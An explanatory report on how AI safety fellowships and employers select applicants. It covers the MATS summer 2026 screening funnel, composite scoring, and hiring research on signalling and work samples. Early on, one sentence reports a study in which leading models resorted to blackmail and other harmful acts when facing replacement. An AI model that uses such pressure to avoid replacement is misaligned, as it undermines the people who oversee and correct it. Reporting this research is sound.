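# Independent technical projects in AI safety hiring

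## Who hires for technical AI safety work, and what counts as an independent project?

An independent project is technical work that a person does without an employer or supervisor assigning it, and that others can inspect. It might be a replication of an earlier experiment, with its code, a test of how a model behaves, or a tool that strangers use. People who want a technical job in AI safety but have no record in the field often hear that they should complete and publish one. MATS, a large research fellowship that many newcomers hope to enter, includes self-directed research and public blog posts in its tips for applicants. How good that advice is depends partly on who is hiring and how many other people want the same places.

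### The work and the employers

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues something its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Much of it looks like ordinary experimental machine learning. For example, some fellows in Anthropic's program for outside researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, with email and access to sensitive information. They found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Other fellows released a method for tracing some of the internal steps a language model takes to produce an output. Some safety work is more theoretical. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, looks for people with a strong mathematical background to work on explaining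 what neural networks do.

The employers fall into four groups: AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and university research groups. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications to a six-month research placement, lists where members of the programme's first cohort now work. The list includes companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates what AI models can do. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, mostly take people on as doctoral students, postdocs and interns.

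These employers differ in the work they offer and the people they look for. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety team that access to frontier models, information about how the company made them, and large amounts of computing power allows research that would be hard to do outside such a company. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted people with some experience of running experiments, while those with ten to thirty also gave priority to communicators and managers.

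A researcher (often called a "research scientist") has the main responsibility for choosing a question, designing the experiment and interpreting the result. A research engineer builds and runs what the experiment needs, such as training code, evaluation pipelines and infrastructure. The two roles overlap so much that Farquhar and Shah treat them as one job, "member of technical staff", with people leaning one way or the other. Some of their posts depend more on engineering skill than on research experience, but their researchers also have to be fairly skilled engineers. Apollo Research, which tests models for the major AI companies, advertises for research scientists and research engineers together. It has a separate post for an evaluations engineer, who runs a round of tests on those companies' models every couple of weeks.

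AI companies also employ people to put safety methods into their products, and this work is harder to enter from outside. An engineer might have to reduce a model's harmful outputs without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reports that the companies rely heavily on their own engineers for this work, because it takes years of industry experience and nobody can study it outside a frontier company. A newcomer's project is therefore a more plausible route to a research team than to a production team.

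### Why so many people start with a fellowship

A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid research placement with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published material on hiring in the field, describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter it.

The main reason is a shortage of people to supervise beginners. According to the MATS interviews, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so organisations look for people who need very little mentoring. They also most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who has worked with them. A fellowship provides this evidence because a mentor sees, over a few months, how someone chooses experiments, writes code and responds when a result makes no sense. Nobody has to offer a permanent job at the end.

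AI companies have started running their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot programme in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the best-documented case because it has published unusually detailed figures on its own selection. The nonprofit programme is based in Berkeley and London and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Each fellow joins a stream, the research group of one mentor or team, and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. The winter 2027 cohort lasts 12 weeks, and MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, with up to $16,000 a month for computing in the technical tracks. Its more than 100 mentors come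 from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% of those who apply get it.

MATS has 631 alumni, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. This figure does not show how many would have found such work anyway, since the programme picks people who already look promising. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do. MATS mentors also choose people for 12 weeks, whereas companies choose them for years. Findings about who gets into MATS are good evidence about MATS, decent evidence about similar fellowships, and weaker evidence about ordinary jobs.

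### How many people want the places

The field is small. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety, estimated that "something like two to three thousand" people work full-time on making AI go well. That figure covers all roles, including policy and operations, so the number doing technical work is smaller.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about as many people as the whole field employs, though both numbers are rough, and someone who does two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. If the numbers are close to right, many of those fellows will not find a job in the field soon unless it grows very fast.

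Getting into a fellowship is itself a contest. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts the completed applications for five successive cohorts:

| MATS cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 |
| 7 | 878 |
| 8 | 1,454 |
| 9 | 1,296 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

The growth is uneven, with two dips, and most of it came from a 71% rise in the last step. MATS made about 120 offers for cohort 10, or roughly one for every 18 applications. It tells applicants that its acceptance rate is 4 to 7%. MATS has also been adding places, including an extra cohort in autumn 2026, so more applications do not necessarily mean worse odds.

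It is harder to say who these applicants are. In the MATS analysis, the share with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6 and 9, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. These figures contradict the analysis's conclusion that the pool is drifting towards people with fewer formal credentials. The doctoral share drops to 8% in cohort 10, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so much of the drop may come from missing answers. Newcomers with a bachelor's degree do seem to be common, though they compete with many people who have more training.

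Other programmes report similar odds. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept 1 to 5%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, with applications up 35% on the year before. SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for three months of part-time, remote research, is less selective. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Its acceptance rate in autumn 2025 was around 18%, according to yeedrag (2025) in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, a blog post by an applicant who had heard the figure secondhand. Applications varied widely by project that season, from five for the least popular to 249 for the most popular.

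Employers publish fewer figures about their hiring. Farquhar and Shah say only that "a fairly small number" of candidates reach the main round of interviews at Google DeepMind.

None of these rates is any one person's chance of getting in somewhere. The same people apply to many programmes, so the pools overlap, and the programmes do not agree about whom they want. yeedrag applied to seven. MATS said no, while SPAR, Astra and ERA said yes, and ERA was by yeedrag's estimate the most selective of them all, at about 1%. (yeedrag was hardly a blank page, having already published a first-author conference paper and done security testing of AI models in an internship.)

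### What counts as an independent project

The definition at the start requires that the person chose the work and that other people can look at it. Most items on applicants' CVs fail at least one of these requirements.

In coursework, an instructor sets the problem and usually knows the answer. A supervised thesis is closer to an independent project, and some students choose their own question, but a supervisor has normally approved the topic, steered the method and read the drafts, so an outsider cannot easily tell whose judgment the result reflects. Paid work may be far more demanding than either, but an employer assigned it, and often nobody outside the company is allowed to see it. A work test is a task that an employer sets during an application to imitate the job. The applicant does it alone but does not choose it, and usually only that employer reads the result.

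Some cases are borderline. A student who finishes a course exercise and then spends a month on a question it raised has begun an independent project. A project still counts if the person doing it asks a researcher for comments or works with a friend. An unpublished notebook does not count yet, however good it is, because no one else can check it. Mentored research at SPAR or MATS does not count either, although MATS uses the phrase "independent research project" for what a fellow does with a mentor's guidance.

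Three examples show the scale of work involved.

One possible independent project is a replication. A group of Anthropic's fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. When a "teacher" model that loves owls writes sequences of numbers, a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Someone could repeat this with a small open model. They would prompt one copy to love owls, have it generate the numbers, remove anything that hints at animals, train a second copy on what is left, and ask that copy many times for its favourite animal. They would also need a comparison copy, trained on numbers from a model with no such prompt, since the model may have liked owls to begin with. They could then try a student built on a different base model, where the fellows found that the effect disappears.

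An independent project can be a small evaluation of a model, such as measuring how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researcher might collect 200 factual questions that the model answers correctly, reply to each answer with a baseless objection, and count the reversals. If the model reverses 60 answers, the rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. A careful write-up would note that this interval is too wide to distinguish the model from one that reverses 33% of its answers. It would also report what happens when the user objects to wrong answers, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the first test.

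An independent project can be a contribution to an open-source tool, such as Inspect, the free software that the UK AI Security Institute maintains for testing AI models. A user might notice that one of Inspect's tests marks correct answers as wrong when they arrive in an unexpected format. They reproduce the fault in a short program, fix the fault and submit the change, which the maintainers publicly accept, reject or send back for revision. The change may be only thirty lines long, but anyone can read all of it and the discussion of whether it was right. At least one MATS stream lists Inspect among the tools it would ideally like applicants to know.

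A portfolio is the set of work that an applicant can point to and others can inspect. It can include several independent projects, as well as work that is not independent, such as a paper from a supervised thesis.

### The newcomer's problem

Employers want people who can already do the work, and newcomers have had little chance to show that they can. Fellowships ease this problem for the people they admit, but everyone else mostly faces the same problem earlier, when applying to the fellowship. MATS does not require prior experience in AI safety, but it says that its strongest candidates have a record of research or relevant skill, along with credible references. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they need no doctorate, published papers or previous work in machine learning, and that it cares far more about whether they can carry out research. This opens the competition to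 many more people, but each must show that ability without relying on degrees or job titles, to reviewers who may have a couple of thousand other applications to read.

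## What happens to an application between submission and offer?

In the summer 2026 round at MATS, a language model screened the applications first and removed about one applicant in ten. A score based on a model's ratings of each person's experience then cut the pool by more than half. Mentors started reading only after both cuts, so applicants with independent projects had to pass them before a mentor could assess their work.

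### The summer 2026 round in numbers

A screen is any step that removes applicants before the final decision. The table shows how many people were left after each one.

| Step | Applicants | Share of all | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the application | 2,203 | 100% | The applicant |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | A language model |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | Mostly a score based on a model's ratings |
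| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | Mentors and their teams |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | Mentors, often after a test or interview |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | A matching process |

Streams ranked 189 applicants, meaning they put them on their lists of people they would accept. The 63 who got no offer went on a waiting list. The largest cut came much earlier, when 1,187 people dropped out between the first screen and mentor review, so no mentor looked at the work of nearly two-thirds of all applicants.

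These counts come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 short pieces in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS data. The analysis was generated on 10 May 2026 and posted on a public page, apparently to help plan the autumn round. MATS does not seem to have published or confirmed it. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives no such counts and does not mention screening by a language model. But it announces 120 fellows, which is consistent with 126 offers, and the 5.7% is within the range of acceptance rates that MATS gives applicants.

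The analysis contains some errors, and its simple counts are more reliable than its conclusions. For example, *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that streams almost never ranked people with low scores, but its table shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth. The number of people who reached mentors is also uncertain. The table above gives 804, while *Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059, which appears to include everyone who applied to a stream, even those who got there by another route.

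Most applicants (1,683) chose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, and 107 of them (6.4%) got offers. Of the 687 who chose theory, 36 (5.2%) got offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

### What the language model read

The first form asked about the applicant's background, experience and motivation. Applicants also ranked a list of AI risks, and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. They then ticked boxes for the kinds of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* suggests replacing the tick boxes with a question about what the applicant had built, published or contributed. An independent project would answer that question well, but it fits awkwardly into a list of courses and programmes, so in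 summer 2026 applicants presumably had to describe such projects in their CVs and written answers.

A language model then removed 212 applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. According to the analysis, the model worked from the text of the application. It is unknown whether it could open links. If it could not, a CV line that read "AI safety project (see GitHub)" gave it almost nothing to judge, however good the code was. It is also unclear how much MATS staff checked the model's decisions.

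The model also produced a recommendation for each stream on each applicant, ranging from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors could see these recommendations when they made their own choices. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the recommendations with the outcomes for 9,143 applicant-stream pairs. Streams ranked the applicant in only 3.0% of the pairs with an "advance" recommendation, but 97.7% of the applicants that streams ranked had an "advance" recommendation.

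The 97.7% is less impressive than it seems, because the model recommended "advance" in 91% of all the pairings. Random recommendations at the same rate would have caught about 91% of the successful applicants. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never reached a mentor, some of whom might have done well if they had. The result shows that the model seldom failed to recommend people whom mentors later chose, but not that it could distinguish them from other applicants.

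This arrangement was new. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each stream reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7 and 8, and MATS added a partial central review in cohort 9. The older system gave applicants many separate chances to impress a researcher. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a blog post about the 2024 round, describes interviews with 12 of the 40 mentors and acceptances from five, which the applicant later learned was unusual. With 2,203 applicants and around 100 mentors, MATS had a good reason to do some sorting first. But an unusual project now has to make sense to a generalist before it reaches a specialist who might be excited by it.

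MATS also checked whether applicants had used language models themselves by running their written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI generated a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%, had at least one answer that Pangram rated as very likely AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use software to polish their English. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and warns of disqualification. Someone who did a real project and then had a chatbot describe it on the form needlessly risked being disqualified.

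### The composite score

On the empirical track, MATS reduced each application to one number, the composite score, and used it to decide which applicants mentors would see. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

Composite = (0.50 × research skills × relevance) + (0.35 × technical execution) + (0.15 × soft skills)

Technical execution is itself a weighted sum:

Technical execution = (0.50 × machine learning engineering) + (0.30 × software engineering) + (0.20 × mathematics)

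A language model produced the ratings by applying a written rubric to the applicant's materials. The relevance multiplier was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted to join, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Applicants made their final choice of streams after this scoring, so the match was presumably based on the interests they had given on the first form.

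Take an invented applicant. The model rates her 3 for research skills and 3 for soft skills. It gives her 3 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering and 2 for mathematics, so her technical execution comes to 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.8. Her composite then depends on relevance:

| Match with the streams | Research skills | Technical execution | Soft skills | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
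| Direct | 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 = 1.50 | 0.35 × 2.8 = 0.98 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 2.93 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.71 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.33 |

Composite scores run from 0 to 4. The weights add up to 1, so the individual ratings probably also go up to 4, though the analysis does not include their scale.

The difference between 2.93 and 2.33 could well have decided whether the applicant reached a mentor, even though her skills are the same in both cases. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average composite of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached mentors and 1.78 for those who did not. It lists the cut-off as 0.00, which cannot be right. But 14 people got through by a special route because of their coding test results, and their average composite was 2.55. If people with scores like that needed a special route,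 our applicant would probably have missed the cut with 2.33 and made it with 2.93.

Nearly everyone in the top fifth of empirical applicants by composite score reached mentors, as did 58% of the next fifth and 16% of the bottom fifth. Some of the low scorers probably advanced on another track, and others came through one of the side routes.

The largest side route was for the 133 applicants whom the model had recommended for a particular stream. Streams ranked 22 of them. They ranked five of the 14 people with top coding scores, a higher rate. A third group had trained with Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally and runs a separate application built around a research project. Fourteen of his trainees had missed the cut in the central process, but eight of them still made a stream's list, possibly his own. These groups are small, but they show that a mentor who has seen someone's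 work can disagree with the composite. No stream ranked any of the 892 other empirical applicants who missed the cut.

### How a project could change the score

The formula has no term for independent projects. A project can only matter by changing one of the ratings or the multiplier.

The clearest way a project could affect an application was through the model's sorting of the skills on a CV, which *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes in simplified form. The model marked a skill as "Familiar" if the applicant had encountered it but showed no practical use of it, "Applied" if there was concrete evidence of use in a project or a job, and "Expert" if the applicant had substantial experience with deeper evidence, such as publications or leadership. These labels then fed into the ratings.

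A project and a job therefore counted as the same kind of evidence for "Applied", so someone who had never had the job might still qualify. Suppose an applicant lists "evaluation of language models" among her skills, having read about it in a course. The model would probably rate that "Familiar". If her CV also says that she tested how many of 200 correct answers a chatbot abandoned, and published the code and results, she has a case for "Applied". One project would rarely be enough for "Expert" on this description.

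A better machine learning engineering rating raises the composite only modestly, by 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 for one full point. One more point in research skills adds 0.50 if the person's experience is directly relevant, but only 0.30 if it is distant.

Relevance could matter more. Suppose our invented applicant is a physicist whose published work has nothing to do with AI, and the model rates her experience as distant. If a project in a stream's own area changes that rating to adjacent, she gains about 0.38. If it changes the rating to direct, she gains 0.60, more than she would get from three extra points in machine learning engineering. On paper, a project helped a capable outsider most by connecting her existing research ability to the work of the streams she wanted. It is unknown whether one project was ever enough to change the multiplier. A model might reasonably still rate her experience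 as distant if she had spent a month on language models and five years on physics.

The analysis does not isolate the effect of having a project. That would require comparing applicants with projects to otherwise similar applicants without them, or running a cheap experiment in which the same model rates the same CV with and without the project.

The weights are also open to question. MATS chose them by judgement, whereas *Are the composite weights right?* fitted them to the choices that streams made. In that fit, research skills adjusted for relevance got 57% of the weight, mathematics got 23% and machine learning engineering got zero. The zero is strange for a programme full of machine learning experiments, and it may come from the overlap between engineering and the other ratings. The fit also rests on only 480 applicants, of whom streams ranked 65. Still, it does not support the idea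 that mentors were mainly looking for more engineering among the people they saw.

### What mentors saw

Applicants who reached the third stage chose streams and answered each stream's questions. The analysis covers 9,143 pairings between 1,059 people and 46 streams, so the average person applied to between eight and nine streams, and the average stream had about 200 applicants. Redwood Research's stream had 314 applicants and ranked four. A UK AI Security Institute stream that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses had 259 and ranked ten.

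Reading 200 applications at five minutes each takes more than 16 hours. MATS encourages applicants to show public work but does not say whether mentors open the links, and the selection analysis has no data on this either. A mentor might plausibly read all 200 applicants' answers but look at the code of only a few. Applicants would then have to persuade the mentor, when they first mention a project in an answer, that its code is worth opening.

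Mentors departed from the composite when they ranked applicants. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations ran from −0.60 to 0.88, where 1 means the same order as the composite and −1 means the exact reverse. Many of these lists had fewer than ten names, so much of the spread is probably chance, but a stream that copied the scores would have had a correlation of 1. The differences leave some room for a project that one mentor values and another ignores.

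Reviewers also received references at this stage. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. The reference may not have caused the difference, since someone who has worked with a safety researcher probably has relevant experience as well. Projects done entirely alone have a disadvantage here, because nobody else can describe how the person worked.

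Many mentors then set a test. In one, which was optional for streams, applicants evaluated a fictional research direction. The test was meant to measure research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took it, and graders flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools. Streams still ranked three of those 24 applicants.

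Anthropic and OpenAI set a longer work test for the stream they run jointly. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that they considered all of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who had reached the third stage by the usual route, and sent between 80 and 112 of them a five-hour research-engineering task. Of the 87 people who completed it, six got offers from the stream. Another 80 were no longer being considered for that stream after the test, but 29% of them still made at least one stream's ranked list.

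A previous project doesn't add marks to a test like this, though the practice may help. The project has more influence on who gets invited, and it can come up again in an interview.

Mentors ranked applicants and applicants ranked streams, and a matching process used both rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer. Of the 108 people who accepted, 40 got their first choice and 26 got their second or third.

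### An applicant without an AI safety project

*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a blog post by someone whom OpenAI's safety team accepted for autumn 2026, describes the process from an applicant's perspective. The author had no machine learning experience on their CV. They had studied language models on their own but had no project to show.

The second stage included two tests, one of which was a coding assessment about writing good evaluations of text written by language models. The author found the instructions confusing and scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores other people had posted online. They also wrote about 4,500 words in answer to 14 questions for nine streams. Eight streams rejected them.

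OpenAI's stream invited the applicant to a 25-minute interview. They presented a paper they had received the day before, then discussed their research interests. The interviewer also brought up what they had written for the stream. In it, they had described a possible experiment in detail, including which models they would use and how intermediate results would change their thinking. They thought this answer was the main reason they got the interview.

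So a person can get in without an independent project in AI safety, and a good proposal can partly make up for not having one. But the author had already written or co-written three papers in mathematics and automated planning, one of them with a well-known researcher, and was working as a software engineering intern at a large technology company. Under the summer formula, they would probably have had high research skills with distant relevance. An applicant without the papers could not count on the same result from the same proposal. The author had also failed to get into Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship earlier.

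### The winter 2027 process

MATS changed the order of events again for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Its application page sets out three stages.

First, applicants completed a general form by 6 September. They gave their background, two answers of about 200 to 600 words and the names of two referees, and for some tracks they answered a few further questions. The form also included a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. MATS says no special preparation is necessary for the test.

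Empirical applicants who passed this stage then took one or two standardised assessments, covering research taste, technical implementation or both. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Only those who passed went on to choose streams and answer the streams' questions. Applicants on the other tracks, such as theory or biosecurity, chose streams without taking the assessments.

Mentors reviewed their applicants in October and early November, often using their own interviews and work tests. The matching process then produced offers, which were due by mid-November.

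For the empirical track, this means applicants face more tests before mentors see their applications. In summer 2026, the research-taste test came after the cut, and each stream could decide whether to use it. For winter 2027, it was one of the assessments that could stop an applicant from reaching any stream. Someone with an excellent project who did badly on the coding assessment may therefore have been rejected before any mentor looked at the project. It is hard to say how likely that was, because MATS does not publish how it weighs the assessments against an applicant's background. The autumn applicant's low score shows only that one bad result did not always lead to rejection.

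MATS also does not say who or what read the first form, whether the composite score was still used, or whether anybody opened links at this point. In its announcement of the round, MATS said that it welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. The short reasoning test suits that aim because it lets such people show ability that does not depend on their CVs. It also makes a project slightly less necessary as proof of general ability, but a project remains just as useful for showing that someone can finish a piece of research.

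### How ordinary jobs differ

Companies hire for particular posts, so an application that fails to interest one team usually has fewer other readers than one sent to 46 streams with different tastes. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, gives independent work unusual prominence. It tells applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or contributions to open-source software at the top of their CVs. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, and about half have doctorates.

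This advice implies that the first reader of a CV is looking for such work. Anthropic does not say whether this is a recruiter, an engineer or software, or whether the reader follows the links.

The interviews for technical posts include live coding in a shared online notebook or on CodeSignal, which sells standardised programming tests. Candidates may look things up, but Anthropic advises them to know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough not to lose time. Interviewers also ask about experience and motivation, so candidates can discuss a project at length and answer follow-up questions. Anthropic suggests that people with engineering backgrounds apply as engineers even if they want to do research, saying they will perform better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction as researchers do.

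The Anthropic Fellows Program is separate from MATS, but in summer 2026 Anthropic considered some MATS applicants for it as well. Those considered only for the Fellows Program did not take the five-hour task. The same CV and project could therefore reach Anthropic through either programme.

Other selection processes have fewer steps. For the MATS Residency, a separate programme with its own application, MATS shortlists applicants, then invites them to an interview or a paid work test, depending on the research area. Candidates get information about the interview panel beforehand. With fewer steps, more of the decision depends on the first review of a candidate's past work.

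Anthropic accepts a new application after 12 months, or sooner if the applicant's experience or skills have changed materially. A substantial new project might count as such a change. Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews, so rejected applicants will not learn whether anyone looked at their earlier project.

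## Why might a project tell an employer more than a CV?

A CV mostly lists where someone has studied and worked, so an employer has to guess how well the person did there. A project might reduce the guesswork for two reasons. Economists would point out that able people find good projects easier to finish, so people who have finished one are more likely to be able. Psychologists would point out that a project can be a sample of the job itself, so an employer can see how well the person does it. The two arguments lead to different advice about what to build, and neither shows that every project is worth more than every CV.

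### Signalling

A signal is something an employer can observe that is more common among able applicants than among others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a signal can stay informative when applicants know employers are looking for it only if able people need less money, time or mental effort to acquire it than others do. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and employers can no longer use it to tell applicants apart.

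In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value for an employer and another produces 2. The employer cannot tell the groups apart but can see how much education each person has. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

Reaching the education standard, *y\**, raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs less productive workers *y\**, so they don't meet it if *y\** is above 1. It costs more productive workers only *y\**/2, so they meet it if *y\** is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

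The same reasoning applies if we replace education with a project. At a standard of 0.8, both groups would do the project and the employer would learn nothing from it. At 2.5, neither group would. So a project that anyone can finish in an afternoon by following a tutorial is a poor signal, and so is one that would take an able newcomer two years, because hardly anyone will attempt it.

Signalling can also be wasteful. If the standard rises from 1.1 to 1.9, the employer learns nothing new, but the able group gives up 0.95 instead of 0.55. Applicants who keep making their projects more elaborate to outdo each other could end up working much longer for the same places.

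In practice, how hard a project is to complete depends on more than ability. A student with a free summer can spare 150 hours more easily than a nurse with two children, and AI tools make many projects easier for everyone. Spence also noted that something can be a signal for one type of job and not for another. A good web developer may find it easy to make a beautiful interactive website, but it is little evidence of whether they can design an experiment.

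Employers can correct some of their mistakes because they see how the people they hire perform. But Spence pointed out that if some kinds of applicants stay out of a market, employers never get the data that might prove them wrong. Similarly, a laboratory that hired only people with projects would never find out how people without them would have done.

This reasoning applies to CVs too, because they list education, which was Spence's own example. A project is the better signal only if how hard it is to do depends more closely on the abilities the job requires, or if the employer can also judge the work directly. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, and who differ in how much they know. The extended model fits a safety researcher who reads an applicant's code, while Spence's original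 still fits a recruiter who sees only that a project exists.

### Sampling

The psychologists Wernimont and Campbell made a different argument in 1968, starting from the idea that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they recommended searching an applicant's work experience for specific examples of the behaviour that the job requires, and using a work sample or a simulation if there were none. They contrasted such samples with signs, or "indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". For a research engineer, a training script that the applicant wrote and debugged is a sample, while a reasoning test score is a sign of how they might do in the job.

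An independent project can give an employer an example of relevant work from someone whose jobs and courses include none. How much it helps depends on how closely it resembles the job. Replicating an experiment, with a proper comparison and a clear write-up, is much like what a junior researcher does in the first few months. An essay about whether machines could be conscious might be harder to write well, but it is a poor sample of that work.

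The sampling argument depends on the employer judging the quality of the work, so it would hold even if the project took every applicant the same effort. The signalling argument would hold even for a project unrelated to the job, as long as weaker applicants found it harder. An applicant who believed only in signalling might choose the most difficult project they could finish, while one who believed only in sampling would choose an ordinary project and do it well.

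### What research on work samples found

Psychologists have tested the sampling idea mainly with work sample tests, in which applicants or employees do a few of the job's real tasks. A welder might weld a joint, which an assessor then scores. Researchers then measure the test's predictive validity, meaning how closely its scores track job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. Predictive validity is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

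*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research and gave work samples a validity of 0.54, the highest of the 19 methods it compared. That figure came from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), which reported it for selection based on current job performance. For entry-level jobs, the 1984 paper found that ability tests predicted performance best, with a validity of 0.53.

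More recent estimates are lower. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for the imprecision of performance measures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, adopted the 0.33 and revised the figures for many other methods:

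| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed method.

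These correlations are easier to interpret as chances. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.54 means that someone in the top half of the scores has about a 68% chance of being in the top half for performance. At 0.33 the chance is about 61%, and at 0.07 it is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. A work sample is therefore useful, but an employer who relied on it alone would make many mistakes.

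Results also vary a lot around these averages from one setting to another. In their follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest thinking of structured interviews as 0.42 "plus or minus .24". Work samples vary less, with most results between about 0.21 and 0.45.

### Why the estimates fell

The figure for work samples fell because Roth and his co-authors used newer data and left out flawed studies. An influential older review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its studies compared only the best and worst thirds of a group, which exaggerates a correlation. In others, the person who rated job performance had also run the test or knew the score. Roth and his co-authors found an average correlation of 0.69 across six results with this last problem.

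The estimates for cognitive tests and interviews fell mainly because of a dispute about range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers study only people who were already selected. Height matters in basketball, for instance, but it predicts performance less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Researchers therefore adjust correlations upwards to estimate how well a test would work on all applicants.

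To make the adjustment properly, researchers need to know how much scores vary among applicants as well as among the people hired. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by some other method, so their scores vary almost as much as applicants' do. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the original method had a correlation of 0.5 with the test, and the employer hired 30% of applicants, the spread of scores would shrink by only about a tenth. Earlier researchers had often taken a large adjustment from the few studies of applicants and applied it to the rest.

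For cognitive tests, Hunter had estimated the spread among applicants by pooling employees from many different jobs. The average correlation in his data was 0.28. Allowing for imprecise supervisor ratings raised it to 0.36, and using that spread to adjust for range restriction raised it by 42%, to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues rejected the range restriction adjustment, added other sets of studies, and arrived at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which analyzed studies from this century, found only 0.22.

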